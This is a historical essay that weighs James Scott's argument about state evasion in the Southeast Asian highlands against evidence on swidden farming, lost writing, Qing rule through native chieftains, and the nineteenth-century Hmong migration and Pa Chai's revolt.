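All these practices hindered rulers, but each also has a more ordinary explanation, and people might have lived in much the same way without any state to avoid. Where land is plentiful, swidden usually yields more food per day of work than irrigated rice, as Scott himself says. Cassava gives more food for less labour than almost any other crop. Small, scattered settlements suffer less from epidemics. Hill Karen moved their villages to avoid tribute, but also after a run of deaths, a bad omen or a dream.

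We could tell these motives apart by looking for places where a ruler's demands changed while the soil, climate and amount of free land stayed the same. If people switched to swidden or root crops when demands rose, and switched back when demands fell, escape would be the likely reason.

A few cases come close to showing that people chose how to farm in order to evade the state. In the 1980s Burmese peasants secretly planted sweet potatoes, despite a government ban, because the government paid ruinously low prices for the crops it recommended and could not easily find or seize sweet potatoes. During the exodus under the Burmese king Bò-daw-hpaya, so many families turned to shifting cultivation that tax officials had to create a new category for the abandoned rice land. But these families were fleeing famine as well as the king's demands, so their motive is less clear.

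The Punan Lusong of Borneo had begun growing rice before 1940 and went back to the forest when the Japanese invaded, as the escape theory predicts. But they did not return to fixed farming until 1961, sixteen years after the Japanese left. They may have stayed because sago palm, a forest staple, gives at least twice as many calories as hill rice for the same work.

If people accepted a much worse life to stay hidden, that would also suggest they farmed as they did to avoid states. The Karen in the hiding villages accepted such a life, with poor harvests, but they were fleeing an army, so their case is little help in explaining why a village that had been in the hills for generations farmed as it did. For that, we would need to compare villages with similar land at different distances from a state, including some with no state anywhere near. Scott makes few such comparisons. The anthropologist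 Fredrik Barth, in a review that a reader quotes beneath *Zomia reconsidered*, thought "a failure of comparative method" had weakened Scott's conclusions.

The historian Mandy Sadan (2010), who works on the Kachin, objects more broadly to the idea that resistance to the state produced hill society, though she accepts that some people fled to the hills. She argues that many peoples in what is now Yunnan cared very little about the state for much of their history, and that their trade, religion and relations with one another need explaining too. She also points out that the British recruited soldiers most eagerly from the groups who lived highest in the Kachin mountains, which we would not expect if people had gone up there to avoid states.

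Hill people probably understood how well these practices protected them and relied on them in emergencies. The evidence that they designed their everyday farming around escape is much weaker.

### Did anyone give up writing on purpose?

Scott suggests that a people could lose writing either because it lapsed or because they chose to give it up. In the first case, a group that fled would have left most of its readers behind, because probably fewer than one person in a hundred in these kingdoms could read, and those few had the most to gain by staying and assimilating. The hills had no tax registers to keep and no official posts to win, so the readers who did leave had little reason to teach their children to read. Something similar happened in Greece, where writing vanished after the palaces fell around 1100 BCE and returned about four centuries later in a different script.

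Scott's bolder explanation is that some peoples dropped writing, or chose not to take it up again, because written records served rulers. In one Akha legend, people kill their own would-be king after he introduces a census. Scott concedes that the evidence for a deliberate choice is almost entirely circumstantial.

Sadan spent years studying the everyday and ritual forms of Jinghpaw, the language of the largest Kachin group, and found no evidence that its speakers had once written it and then stopped. She adds that when colonial officials first met the Singpho, a branch of the same people in Assam, some Singpho chiefs could read Assamese or Burmese. Jinghpaw chiefs used writing in their dealings with neighbouring states.

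Her first point weakens Scott's account less than it appears to, because the literate people he describes would mostly have used Chinese or some other state's script, and a people could lose that script without leaving any trace in its own language. The chiefs are a bigger problem for him because they treated writing as a useful skill, not a danger.

The legends do not fit very well with the idea that people gave up writing deliberately, either. In most of them, people lose their writing through hunger, carelessness or theft. The Akha eat their buffalo-hide books while fleeing, and the Karen brother leaves his book on a tree stump, where animals eat it. When a missionary devised a script for the Hmong, many welcomed it as the return of a book they had lost. A people that had given up writing to stay free would probably tell a prouder story. Some groups may well have lost writing when they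 fled, but there is hardly any evidence that they did so on purpose.

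## How did China replace native chieftains with its own officials in the southwest?

In 1200 many separate rulers governed what is now southwestern China. By 1750 Chinese institutions were firmly in control there, according to the historian John Herman's *Amid the Clouds and Mist* (2007). For much of the time in between, Chinese courts ruled the hills through local men they had given titles. Replacing these men with officials took centuries. Some of the hardest places to conquer had no such men.

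### A title in exchange for soldiers

The Mongols created most of these native chieftain (*tusi*) offices while they ruled China as the Yuan dynasty, which ended in 1368, and the Ming and Qing courts kept them. According to Herman (2017), a *tusi* swore allegiance to the throne, and in return the court recognised him and his descendants as hereditary rulers of a particular territory and its people. The court also promised to support him against local rivals and gave him better access to Chinese markets than his neighbours had.

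Many chieftains came from societies that had rulers long before any court began appointing chieftains. The Yi of northwest Guizhou, for example, already had their own script and a form of leadership called *gou* (Wen and Huang, 2005, *The Policy of "Gaitu guiliu" and Transformation of the Power Structure*).

The court mainly wanted soldiers from the native chieftains. A chieftain could tax his subjects and keep the proceeds, but in return he had to supply men and equipment for imperial campaigns (Karlach 2025, *Between Officialdom and Nativeness*). Some chieftains also owed tribute. The Cen family, who ruled Sicheng on the border of Guizhou and Guangxi, had lesser chieftains under them who paid tribute to both the Ming court and the Cen.

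Ruling through native chieftains saved the court the expense of feeding a garrison in the hills. A fourth-century history explains why the Chinese commander Zhuge Liang went home after defeating Meng Huo, a Yunnan leader, in 225. He said that any officials he left behind would need troops to protect them, and the troops would have nothing to eat. *Upland leaders of the internal frontier and Ming governance of western Yunnan* (Daniels 2020) notes that Chinese readers have taken the story as proof of Zhuge's cleverness, but that people in Yunnan could just as well see it as a victory for Meng Huo.

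In theory the arrangement was temporary. The court expected chieftains to learn its rituals and send their sons to Confucian schools until ordinary officials, who did not inherit their posts, could take over. The Chinese name for this conversion to direct rule is *gaitu guiliu*, which Jodi Weinstein translates in *Empire and Identity in Guizhou* (2014) as "reform the native and return to the regular".

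### Raw and cooked

Chinese officials also sorted hill peoples into "cooked" (*shu*) and "raw" (*sheng*). Cooked people had submitted to some recognised authority. In Guizhou, the raw Miao were those with neither an official nor a chieftain over them. (Chinese writers used "Miao" loosely for many hill peoples, including the ancestors of the Hmong.) Officials often used "cooked" and "raw" to rank peoples by how civilised they seemed, but Scott stresses that the distinction was mainly political. A village could be cooked and still keep its own language and customs.

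The categories also oversimplified how people lived under Chinese rule. In western Yunnan under the Ming, Daniels distinguishes lowlanders whom officials registered and taxed, people who lived under native chieftains and were not registered as taxpayers, and upland communities that answered to no outside authority. Guizhou had a similar range. Its ungoverned areas were mostly in the southeast, while the centre and southwest had both chieftains and a few regular officials, but neither governed effectively.

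### Nearly two hundred years for one gorge

The Ming had already replaced some chieftains with officials. In 1413 they annexed Sizhou, one of the four largest chiefdoms in Guizhou, and made Guizhou a province. In 1600 they destroyed another of the four, Bozhou, after its chieftain rebelled. But when Qing armies conquered the southwest in 1659, chieftains still controlled most of the land in Guizhou.

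Iron Chain Gorge, a stretch of steep mountains in western Yunnan about 200 kilometres from north to south, is the best example of how difficult terrain could delay state control. The Ming took the surrounding lowlands in 1382 but did not control the gorge until 1574. Its people raided lowland villages and robbed travellers on the roads between Dali and two provincial capitals. The court had no chieftain there through whom to restrain them.

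They had more than twenty leaders of their own, so Daniels argues that they were not the leaderless hill society Scott described. Shortly before the final campaign, ten of these leaders declared themselves kings, appointed ministers and cast official seals. Daniels thinks they remained an alliance in practice, because none of them gained lasting command over the rest.

After the conquest, the Ming divided the population rather than trying to tax everyone. They registered some households, organised others as native troops under local police chiefs, and put the rest, still unregistered, under a neighbouring chieftain.

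### Why the bargain broke down

The early Qing emperors kept the chieftains but tightened the rules of succession. The Ming had let a chieftain choose his heir by local custom. From 1659 the Qing accepted only direct descendants in the male line, excluded the sons of concubines, and required applicants to submit a genealogy. In 1705 the court also limited titles to candidates who had attended a state school. These rules gave officials a say in who ruled a chiefdom without the expense of ruling it themselves.

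The Kangxi emperor, who reigned until 1722, refused to go further because he distrusted his own officials. The general Wu Sangui, who governed Yunnan and Guizhou for the Qing, had provoked chieftains into revolt and then asked the court for money to suppress them. In 1673 Wu himself rebelled, starting a war that lasted eight years. When a later governor-general asked to remove chieftains by force in 1686, Kangxi replied: "Aren't these Chinese officials making excuses to seize this wealth?"

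His son, the Yongzheng emperor (reigned 1723–35), listened to the officials. In 1724 he accused chieftains of stealing their subjects' livestock, kidnapping women and children, and killing at will. Others complained that chieftains sheltered criminals. On the border of Guizhou and Guangxi, criminals could flee from one province into the other, and the Cen ruler, whose lands lay in both, seldom handed them over.

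Much of this may be true, but the accusations come from the people who wanted the chieftains' lands. Chinese settlers had also caused some of the disorder. They had taken much of the scarce good land around Dingfan and Guangshun, two small administrative towns about 64 kilometres south of the provincial capital, Guiyang. The Zhongjia, now known as the Buyi, raided villages more often as settlement increased, and the settlers' leading families petitioned the government for protection. Yongzheng himself blamed the raids partly on poverty that his officials had failed to relieve.

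### Guizhou, 1724–1727

The court tried out its new policy in this district. A Zhongjia strongman called A Jin ran a network of robbers and kidnappers from the mountains near Dingfan. In 1724 a Qing colonel attacked him with 200 soldiers and later with 300, and retreated both times. One of the colonel's officers burned a village that had never openly helped A Jin, which turned local people against the troops. In November the governor-general sent 2,400 men. With Zhongjia collaborators as guides and interpreters, they caught A Jin within a week. Three centuries after Guizhou became a province, the court still needed a small army to arrest one man this close to the provincial capital, though hiding in the mountains did not protect him from that army for long.

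Officials then planned to build 370 offices and military posts, starting near the towns and working inward. When construction approached Changzhai, residents kept the builders out and burned what was already built. They flogged an officer who came to reason with them and sent him back naked.

Ortai (E'ertai), who took charge of Yunnan and Guizhou in February 1726, favoured force. He told the emperor that an attack would make an impression on all the Miao, not just on the Zhongjia. His commanders wanted to strike before the hot, rainy season began at the end of May. The fighting didn't start until June, but his troops still won, and most villages fell within days. He had 4,000 to 5,000 regular soldiers and more than 1,000 native troops, against people with spears and knives but no firearms.

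Ortai stationed another 350 soldiers in the area and appointed a magistrate. He offered tax amnesties and a monthly grain allowance to bring farmers back. Officials drew up population registers, gave surnames to people who had none, and grouped households into units responsible for public security. They also urged men to wear the queue, the hairstyle that showed loyalty to the Qing. Weinstein describes this as making the people legible, in Scott's sense. The measures also show how much a government had to do before it could tax a hill district, including supporting farmers in the first years.

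The next conquest involved no fighting. Ortai wanted the Hongshui River as the boundary between Guizhou and Guangxi, but Cen Yingchen, the chieftain of Sicheng, ruled both banks. In 1727 officials invited Cen to a meeting. He sent 3,000 soldiers across the river ahead of him, in case it was a trap. When his spies reported that the officials would not attack unless he did, he sent his men home and surrendered his seal of office. The court exiled him and his family to Zhejiang, on the east coast, and made his lands north of the river part of a new prefecture, Nanlong.

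Weinstein points out that in these districts the chieftains gave in and ordinary villagers fought. A chieftain who surrendered could expect to live comfortably elsewhere, while one who resisted would probably die. Villagers were offered nothing similar for surrendering, and direct rule would stop the raiding that supplemented their poor harvests. Villagers in Nanlong, most of whom kept farming as tenants of the same landowners, did not protest at first.

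This supports part of Scott's argument about leaders. The Cen family's ruler could surrender the whole territory, so the court gained it by frightening one man. The Miao of southeast Guizhou had no comparable ruler. Officials there used both persuasion and force. Persuasion sometimes worked, but Ma (2007), in *Lun Yongzheng chao kaipi qian dongnan Miaojiang zhengce de yanbian*, finds that efforts to open the area usually ended in armed force.

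The early successes encouraged the emperor to expect the same elsewhere, but campaigns against the Miao in southeast Guizhou, the Yi in northeast Yunnan and the Tai in southern Yunnan were far bloodier. By January 1728, according to Herman's *Empire in the Southwest* (1997), officials in four provinces were calling the abolition of chieftaincies "senseless", and critics described Ortai as a reckless opportunist.

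### Was it about copper?

Qing subjects used copper coins for everyday purchases, and the government imported much of the metal from Japan, which restricted its exports in 1715. Over the two reigns, the price of copper rose from 12 taels (a unit of silver) per 100 *jin*, about 60 kilograms, to more than 20. Yunnan had plenty of copper, much of it in chieftains' territory.

Fang and Kung (2024), in *The Balancing Act of Indirect and Direct Rule*, tested whether copper explains which chiefdoms the court took over. They followed 715 chiefdoms from 1661 to 1735 and compared those in districts with and without copper deposits as the copper price changed. By their main estimate, a price rise from 12 to 20 taels increased a chiefdom's chance of coming under direct rule by about 17 percentage points more in copper districts than elsewhere. They found no significant effect when they repeated the test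 with silver deposits.

Their figures also show that having an army only partly protected a chieftain. The same price rise increased the chance of conversion by about 19 percentage points for copper chiefdoms without armies and by about 13 for those with them. This supports a milder version of their conclusion that the court targeted weak chieftains and left those with armies alone.

It is less clear that the court held back from replacing armed chieftains because they were more likely to fight. In the 91 cases where Fang and Kung examined chieftains' reactions, those with armies resisted less often than those without. Among chieftains with copper, roughly a third of those with armies resisted, compared with seven-tenths of those without. The court may have chosen to replace only the armed chieftains it expected to yield, in which case these figures are weak evidence about the others. Armed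 chieftains were also useful. A governor-general of Sichuan reported that a road full of bandits became safe after chieftains sent soldiers to guard it.

They also found that districts that had adopted the sweet potato were more likely to come under direct rule, which complicates the story of the escape crops. The sweet potato grew where rice and wheat did badly, so it could help people live beyond the state's reach, but it could also feed the soldiers, miners and settlers who helped the state expand. The link between the crop and direct rule is only a correlation, and settlers may have brought the plant with them.

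Fang and Kung report that copper output rose from almost nothing to around 10,000 tons after conversion. That starting figure may be too low. Kim (2014) writes in *The Tangdan Copper Mines and the 1733 Earthquake* that Yunnan's mines seem to appear suddenly in the records of the late 1730s partly because the government had only just begun to pay attention to them.

Copper does not explain the replacement of chieftains in Guizhou very well. Dingfan and Guangshun had little worth extracting. Nanlong had silver and timber, but Weinstein finds from officials' letters that they mainly wanted order. Officials also cared about Guizhou because the route to Yunnan ran through it, and Yunnan led to Tibet, where the Qing were competing with the Zunghar Mongols for influence.

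Herman shows in *Collaboration and Resistance on the Southwest Frontier* that the court was appointing new native chieftains in eastern Tibet during the same fifteen years that it was abolishing them in Yunnan and Guizhou. Officials used chieftains to enter a region they could not yet govern, and removed them where they could govern without them.

### The risings

Millions of Chinese moved to the southwest in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Weinstein thinks that in central and southwestern Guizhou the migration was a by-product of conversion to direct rule, though officials welcomed it. The migration brought hill farmers into competition with settlers whom the government was more inclined to protect, and Guizhou had three large wars that historians call Miao rebellions.

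The first revolt began in 1735 in the southeast, which Qing troops had only just occupied. By the government's count, its forces killed about 17,600 people in battle, captured some 25,000 and destroyed more than 1,200 settlements before the war ended in 1736. Commanders had reason to exaggerate the number killed, but the battle figure leaves out anyone who starved after soldiers burned the villages. The new emperor, Qianlong, then exempted the area from land tax and allowed the Miao to settle disputes among themselves by their own customs, so the survivors kept some of what they had fought for. The tax exemption suggests that revenue was not the main reason for holding the area.

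In 1795 Miao on the border between Guizhou and Hunan rose up, largely because they had lost land to settlers. The two senior commanders the court sent both died during the campaign in 1796, and some fighting continued until 1806. There is no reliable death toll. Officials afterwards built walls and forts and settled soldier-farmers along the edge of the Miao area. In 1797 the Zhongjia of Nanlong also rebelled, seventy years after Ortai had acquired the district without fighting.

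The third war, from 1854 to 1873, was by far the worst. It is known as the Miao Rebellion, though many of the rebels were Chinese or belonged to other minorities. The loss of life was certainly enormous, but the evidence does not support a precise number. The usual figure is 4.9 million dead out of a population of 7 million in Guizhou. But the government's registers listed only about 5.4 million people in the province around 1850, and although they missed many hill villagers, nobody knows how many. Counts of missing people also tend to include those who fled, along with deaths from hunger and disease. Many survivors left, and some went south into the mountains of Vietnam and Laos.

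### Where chieftains lasted

Guizhou's steep mountains made conquest more expensive, which often deterred the government in the three centuries after 1413. The terrain was no easier by 1726, but settlers were asking for protection and the government needed copper and a secure road to Tibet, so it was willing to pay for campaigns that earlier courts had avoided.

The court continued to rule many places through native chieftains. Fang and Kung count around 750 chiefdoms on the southwestern frontier even after Ortai's campaigns. If the 91 cases in their study of resistance include every attempt they found to replace a chieftain with officials, the court had tried this in only about one chiefdom in eight.

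Malaria protected some of the remaining chieftains. Magistrates posted near Sicheng spent at least half the year elsewhere to avoid it, and in southwestern Yunnan it also discouraged Chinese migration. Since malaria was mainly a lowland disease, the people it protected included valley rice farmers such as the Tai. Altitude had little to do with the survival of Mengmao, a Tai chiefdom on the Burmese border that kept its hereditary rulers until 1955.

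In the Liangshan mountains of southern Sichuan, the court deposed the Yi chieftains of Mahu, who retreated into the highlands. About a century later, disorder on the frontier forced it to reinstate them. Karlach found that the same families lost and regained office several times. The highlands were not a refuge for everyone who lived there, because the Yi of Liangshan kept slaves until the Communist government imposed its reforms in the mid-1950s.

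## Why did the Hmong leave China, and how did they live in the mountains further south?

The Hmong migration is probably the best-documented movement of people into the Massif. Most of it happened in the second half of the nineteenth century, so travellers, missionaries and colonial officers met the migrants or their children. That makes it a fairer test of Scott's account than unrecorded flights before 1500.

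### Miao and Hmong

Chinese writers used "Miao" so loosely that a record of "Miao" may not refer to the Hmong. Michaud and Culas (1997) point out in *Les Hmong de la péninsule indochinoise* that the word disappeared from historical writing for several centuries and became common again only under the Ming. They are wary of any claim about Miao history before about the fourteenth century.

In China today, Miao is the official name for four related peoples, the Hmong, Hmu, Qo Xiong and Hmau, who cannot understand one another's languages. The Hmong are the largest of the four, and nearly all the Miao who moved to Southeast Asia were Hmong. Older French and English sources call them "Meo".

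Many of the rebels in the Miao Rebellion of 1854–73 were not Miao. The historian Robert Jenks argues in *Insurgency and social disorder in Guizhou* that the Qing government wanted to blame the turmoil on a minority it considered inferior and unruly.

### When did they arrive?

Some authors date the Hmong's arrival in Vietnam to as early as four hundred years ago. Michaud and Culas found no eyewitness account or local chronicle that mentions them there before the nineteenth century. They suspect that the early dates belong to the Yao (also called Mien), a related people whom the Vietnamese sometimes grouped with the Hmong. The Yao had written charters, some of which record their arrival in Tonkin, the French name for northern Vietnam, in the early 1700s. The Hmong had no similar documents, so the early dates for their arrival depend heavily on memory.

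| Date | Place | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–20 | Laos | First families arrive | Oral history collected by the Hmong scholar Yang Dao |
| About 1848 | Northwestern Vietnam | Armed Hmong arrive from Sichuan | A Tai lord's boyhood memory, published in 1904 |
| About 1850 | Upper Clear River, Vietnam | Hmong kill the inhabitants and take their land | Local memories, published in 1904 |
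| 1860 | Northern Vietnam | Several thousand Miao soldiers cross from Yunnan | French books of 1906 and 1924 |
| 1875 | Nong Het, Laos | A man joins an aunt who already lives there | Family tradition |
| 1880 | Nan, now in Thailand | A "growing population" of Hmong and Yao | An English traveller who saw them |
| 1929 | Tak, western Thailand | Hmong are living in the province | Observation at the time |

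Only the last two rows are based on observations made at the time. Michaud and Culas warn that Yang Dao's dates could easily be wrong by several decades. The Tai lord, Deo Van Tri, may also have dated his memory too early. He said the newcomers belonged to the "White Flags", but armed bands with such names mostly entered Vietnam after the Qing defeated the Taiping rebels in 1864. Small groups of Hmong probably arrived before 1850, but there is far better evidence for a much larger movement between the 1860s and the 1890s.

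The migrants usually travelled in groups of a few households, which joined others and split up again. François Marie Savina, a French missionary who lived among the Hmong, wrote in 1924 that those in Tonkin had all come from Yunnan and those in Laos had come from Tonkin. Some went on from Laos into Siam.

Language and population distribution support this route. The two Hmong dialects spoken in Thailand closely resemble one spoken in southern China, and the Hmong population thins out from Guizhou through Vietnam and Laos to Thailand.

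Genetic evidence also points to a recent migration. *Differentiated genomic footprints suggest isolation and long-distance migration of Hmong-Mien populations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DNA from 440 people in 33 populations. Relatives inherit identical stretches of DNA from a common ancestor, and these stretches get shorter over the generations. The longest shared stretches connected the Miao and Yao of inland China with the Hmong and their linguistic relatives in Southeast Asia, so these groups had common ancestors fairly recently. This method cannot distinguish a migration in the 1820s from one in the 1870s, or show why people moved.

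Nobody counted the migrants, but Michaud and Culas estimate that there were several tens of thousands. We can check this roughly against later figures. Around 1990 there were just under a million Hmong in Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and the refugee communities overseas. If their numbers had grown by 2.5 per cent a year, there would have been about 83,000 of them in 1890, or nearly 140,000 if the rate was 2 per cent. The estimate is therefore plausible only if the population grew quickly, and the true number of migrants may have been higher.

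### Driven out, or looking for land?

Chinese settlers had been taking hill farmers' land for generations before the main migration. Maize, which reached China in the sixteenth century, let farmers from the crowded plains move up the slopes. Michaud and Culas rank this loss of land and excessive taxes among the main causes of conflict with the Qing.

An informant told a missionary in Sichuan that *Swa*, the local Miao word for the Chinese, meant "be idle", because Chinese landlords lived on the rent of Miao who did the work. *Problems in the Ethnography of the Hmong* suggests that he may have invented this etymology, but it still shows his bitterness toward his landlords.

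War best explains why so many people left when they did. Between 1850 and 1873 the Taiping rebels, the rebels of Guizhou and the Muslims of Yunnan all fought the Qing, and defeated troops escaped over the border in armed bands. The largest band, the Black Flags, built a fortress at Lao Cai, on the Red River, and taxed trade on the river. *The Montagnards and the State in Northern Vietnam from 1802 to 1975* (Michaud 2000) cites villagers who told French officials that the Hmong came in large numbers alongside Black Flag parties. Some of the newcomers were therefore fleeing one army while belonging to another. If local memories are right, they also drove other people from their homes in the upper Clear River valley.

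But war does not explain how far they went. Michaud and Culas know of no conflict or outside pressure that drove the Hmong from Laos deep into Siam. French taxes cannot have started that movement, because the English traveller saw Hmong in Nan thirteen years before Laos became a French protectorate. More likely, the Hmong kept moving because they were swidden farmers who needed new land. There was plenty of thinly settled forest ahead of them, while many slopes in southern China had lost their trees and their soil was worn out. Famine and livestock disease in the later nineteenth century gave people further reasons to go.

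Opium's role in the migration is harder to determine. The Qing government encouraged its subjects to grow it from 1858, to compete with British imports from India, and then fought hill farmers for the profits. Michaud and Culas link this rivalry to the revolts. The rivalry cannot have started the war in Guizhou, which broke out in 1854, but it may have made the war worse. Opium probably mattered more in drawing the Hmong south, because the French and British welcomed people who knew how to grow poppies.

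### The people who stayed

Most Miao never left China. The news site Sixth Tone gives about 10 million in China today, compared with about 1.5 million Hmong in Vietnam, Laos and Thailand. The 10 million include the Hmong and the three other Miao peoples, so the share of Hmong who live abroad must be higher than these totals suggest. There is no official count of the Hmong in China.

Where people lived seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they had rebelled in determining who left China. The wars of 1735 and 1854 began in Hmu country, in southeastern Guizhou, and that of 1795 began among the Qo Xiong. If defeat in these great revolts had mainly determined who left, we would expect many Hmu and Qo Xiong among the migrants, but only a few Hmu villages appeared in Vietnam and Laos. The Hmong lived further west, closer to the frontier and to the fighting in Yunnan.

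The western Hmong also knew where to go. Muslim traders from Yunnan, known as the Haw, ran caravans of mules and small horses as far as the ports of Burma and Siam. They sold salt, metal and cloth in remote villages and bought musk, bear bile and medicinal plants. Old Hmong men in Laos and Vietnam remembered working for the traders as guides, and some said they had first seen fertile, almost empty land on these journeys. News of the land spread quickly within clans.

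Of those who stayed in China, some moved to higher ground within Guizhou, Sichuan or Yunnan, while others fought, accepted Chinese rule or gradually became Chinese. We know very little about why one household left and its neighbour did not.

Nearly all the Hmong of Southeast Asia descend from people who moved there recently, and Scott is right that many of these migrants were escaping a state's armies, taxes and settlers. But the documented migration was from one set of hills to another. The Hmong of the 1860s were already a hill people, not lowland rice farmers who had fled uphill. The ancestors of the Hmong and Yao separated from those of the southern Chinese more than 7,000 years ago, according to an estimate by He et al., although some Miao groups have mixed with the Chinese since.

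The Hmong may have moved uphill earlier. The linguist André-Georges Haudricourt found that Hmong has a rich vocabulary for irrigated rice farming that does not look borrowed, which suggests that the Hmong once farmed this way. This fits Scott's idea that some hill peoples gave up fixed fields, but it does not show that the Hmong had lived under a lowland king, since people can also irrigate terraces in the hills.

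### Above everyone else

When the Hmong reached Tonkin, Tai farmers already held the good valley land. Deo Van Tri recalled that his father, a valley lord, failed to keep the newcomers out and then let them settle wherever they liked on the high plateaus. His father lost little by this, because his own people grew rice lower down. The Hmong lived high up partly because nobody powerful wanted that land.

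The Hmong also had their own reasons to choose the highlands. According to Michaud and Culas, migrants looked for good soil in a fairly isolated place, generally above 1,000 metres and preferably near a Haw caravan route, where they could get salt and iron. The cooler land also had less malaria.

Living in the mountains did reduce the Hmong's taxes. Michaud found that the Vietnamese court taxed settled groups near the Red River delta quite heavily, while the more mobile peoples higher up largely escaped its control. But the Hmong would have needed crops suited to steep, unirrigated slopes even if there had been no taxes to avoid.

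Maize was one such crop. It had helped Chinese settlers push the Hmong off their land, and it also helped the Hmong live in the mountains further south. The other was the opium poppy, which grows well on cool ridges and badly in the hot valleys below. Farmers could sow poppies among the ripening maize and harvest the opium early the next year, which gave them a food crop and a cash crop from the same field.

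Hmong communities in Thailand seem to have remained fairly separate from their neighbours. *Autosomal Microsatellite Investigation Reveals Multiple Genetic Components of the Highlanders from Thailand* found that they were genetically similar to one another and the most distinct of the groups it compared. Cultural isolation is a likely reason. If so, these villages took in few outsiders, unlike the mixed refugee communities Scott describes.

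### What opium bought

Opium was worth a great deal for its weight, so a mule could carry a valuable load over mountains that made maize unprofitable to sell. Farmers exchanged it for silver, salt, cloth and tools. In the early twentieth century, the Haw caravans became the main carriers of opium from the mountain villages.

Opium was almost the opposite of Scott's escape crops. A family could not live on it and had to sell it to somebody who controlled a route to market. The family could hide it, but an official who found it could confiscate something small, durable and valuable.

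In Tonkin, Tai middlemen often bought opium from the Hmong on the ridges and sold it to the delta, where the French colonial government ran an opium monopoly. The monopoly was an important source of revenue, so its agents tried to stay on good terms with both the growers and the middlemen. The French therefore had equally strong reasons to leave poppy farmers where they were and to know how much they produced.

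The French also gave the middlemen political power. In 1890 they signed a treaty with Deo Van Tri, who had fought beside the Black Flags, and recognised him as hereditary ruler of a federation of Tai principalities in the northwest. Many Hmong who had escaped Chinese officials now lived under his rule.

In Laos, which became a French protectorate in 1893, the Hmong owed the old tax to the local Lao chiefs and a new one to the French, in silver and opium. In *Bandits or Rebels*, the anthropologist Gary Yia Lee describes how Hmong leaders near Nong Het ambushed the tax collectors in 1896. The French negotiated, and agreed to appoint Hmong canton chiefs who answered directly to them and collected the taxes of their own people.

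The Hmong thus got rid of the Lao officials by accepting a closer relationship with the colonial government. In *Dreams of the Hmong Kingdom*, the historian Mai Na Lee (2015) treats such bargaining as a constant feature of Hmong politics in China, Vietnam and Laos, where the Hmong tried to preserve their autonomy by negotiating with states as well as avoiding them.

### Pa Chai's war

The Hmong of northwestern Tonkin had no such arrangement. Tai officials there made Hmong men come down from the mountains to work without pay and took a tax in opium. *Vue Pa Chay's revolt*, an encyclopedia article, adds that collectors sometimes demanded the same tax several times a year and seized whole poppy harvests.

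In 1918 a Hmong prophet called Pa Chai (also spelled Pa Chay or Batchai) said that God had chosen him to free his people. According to *Shamans and Rebels* (Gunn 1986), a Tai raid on a Hmong settlement set off the fighting. Colonial troops soon suppressed a July outbreak near the hill station of Chapa (now Sa Pa), but the revolt resumed around Dien Bien Phu at the end of October.

Pa Chai first fought the Tai officials, then turned on the French when French soldiers came to help the officials. Troops drove him into Laos, where he gained more followers. At its height the revolt reportedly covered 40,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Switzerland. The French brought in four companies of colonial infantry from elsewhere in Indochina for what was then the largest military expedition in the history of Laos.

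Pa Chai died on 17 November 1921, when his pursuers found his hiding place in Luang Prabang province. The French beheaded many rebel leaders who had surrendered, and made other Hmong watch. They also demanded fifty piastres, or about 1.35 kilograms of silver, for every Lao or Vietnamese soldier killed, as well as payment for houses, cattle and crops. The Hmong handed over 375 kilograms of silver altogether, and some families had to sell or pawn their children.

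Almost everything known about Pa Chai comes from French officers or much later Hmong memories, and even his birthplace is uncertain. Michaud (2020), in *Is This Pa Chay Vue?*, examined three photographs that may show him meeting colonial officials in 1918, in a last attempt to negotiate before the revolt. If they do, the military reports left out an important meeting, and Michaud raises the possibility of an official cover-up. When he took the pictures to villages near Sa Pa in 2019, nobody there said they had heard of Pa Chai.

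Scott's explanation of prophetic revolts fits Pa Chai's revolt well, because the Hmong could no longer escape by crossing a border. They had once crossed a frontier to get away from the Qing, but the French now ruled both sides of the nearest one. When Pa Chai moved from Tonkin to Laos, the French followed him.

His followers' hopes are harder to reconcile with Scott's picture of people who wanted to live without a state. Many believed they were fighting to recover a country the Hmong had lost long ago. A few years earlier, the French had arrested another Hmong leader who claimed to be a king. These people objected to rule by Tai lords and the French, but some would have welcomed a Hmong king.

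### Three frontiers in 1945

By 1945 Hmong villages in Thailand, Laos and Tonkin grew similar crops at similar altitudes, but those in Thailand had the most autonomy. Michaud and Culas report almost a century without serious conflict between the hill peoples and the Thai state, which barely knew who lived in its northern mountains. Thai kings had been content to keep the area as a thinly governed buffer zone as long as nobody there caused trouble.

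Even in Siam, autonomous highlanders were not isolated. *Highland Chiefs and Regional Networks in Mainland Southeast Asia* (Le, Cushman and Jonsson, 2016) tells the life story of a leader of the Mien, a people who moved south at about the same time as the Hmong. He lived first in Laos and then in Nan, and the paper uses his story to show how long highlanders and lowlanders had depended on each other.

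In Tonkin the French mostly let highland villages settle their own disputes, and provided hardly any schools or clinics in the mountains, though French officers governed the border districts. *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* points out that the Hmong in the northwest had neither large settlements nor strong leaders, so the French had nobody to help them organise a militia or a local administration there. But Tai lords still ruled many of these Hmong.

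The French recognised Hmong chiefs in Laos, and the post was valuable enough to fight over. In 1939 the canton chief at Nong Het died and the French gave his position to Touby Lyfoung, from a rival clan. When Japan took over Laos in 1945, Touby hid French paratroopers in the mountains, while the dead chief's son Faydang joined the Lao nationalists. Their clans later fought on opposite sides in the war in Laos.

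## Were most hill people descended from refugees?

The Hmong who moved south in the nineteenth century came from other hills. Scott's claim about descent can hold across the Massif only if a great many hill people elsewhere had ancestors who had lived under a lowland ruler and left. Scott first wrote that the hills were never empty, but that runaways and their descendants "tended to prevail" in numbers in the long run. Sixteen pages later, he called the contribution of flight "difficult to judge" because so little is known about hill populations a thousand years ago.

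### Four reports of people going uphill

Scott's most direct evidence is a handful of reports about particular groups. The Ganan, about 8,000 people near the headwaters of the Mu River in Burma, claim descent from subjects of the Pyu, an early rice kingdom. Enemies destroyed the Pyu centres between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, and the Ganan say their ancestors went upriver to be "away from the battlefields". A nineteenth-century missionary described a group of Karen who had fled the Siamese into an almost inaccessible gorge. J. G. Scott, a British official, believed that the hill peoples around Kengtung had farmed the plain there until Thai invasions drove them out.

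The fourth report concerns Möng Hkawn, a valley town in the far north of Burma. Its people fled Burmese taxes and conscription during an invasion of Assam in the early nineteenth century. But according to the passage Scott quotes, the Shan went to remote glens and valleys along the Chindwin River, while the Kachin went into the mountains. The lowlanders may simply have moved to a more secluded lowland.

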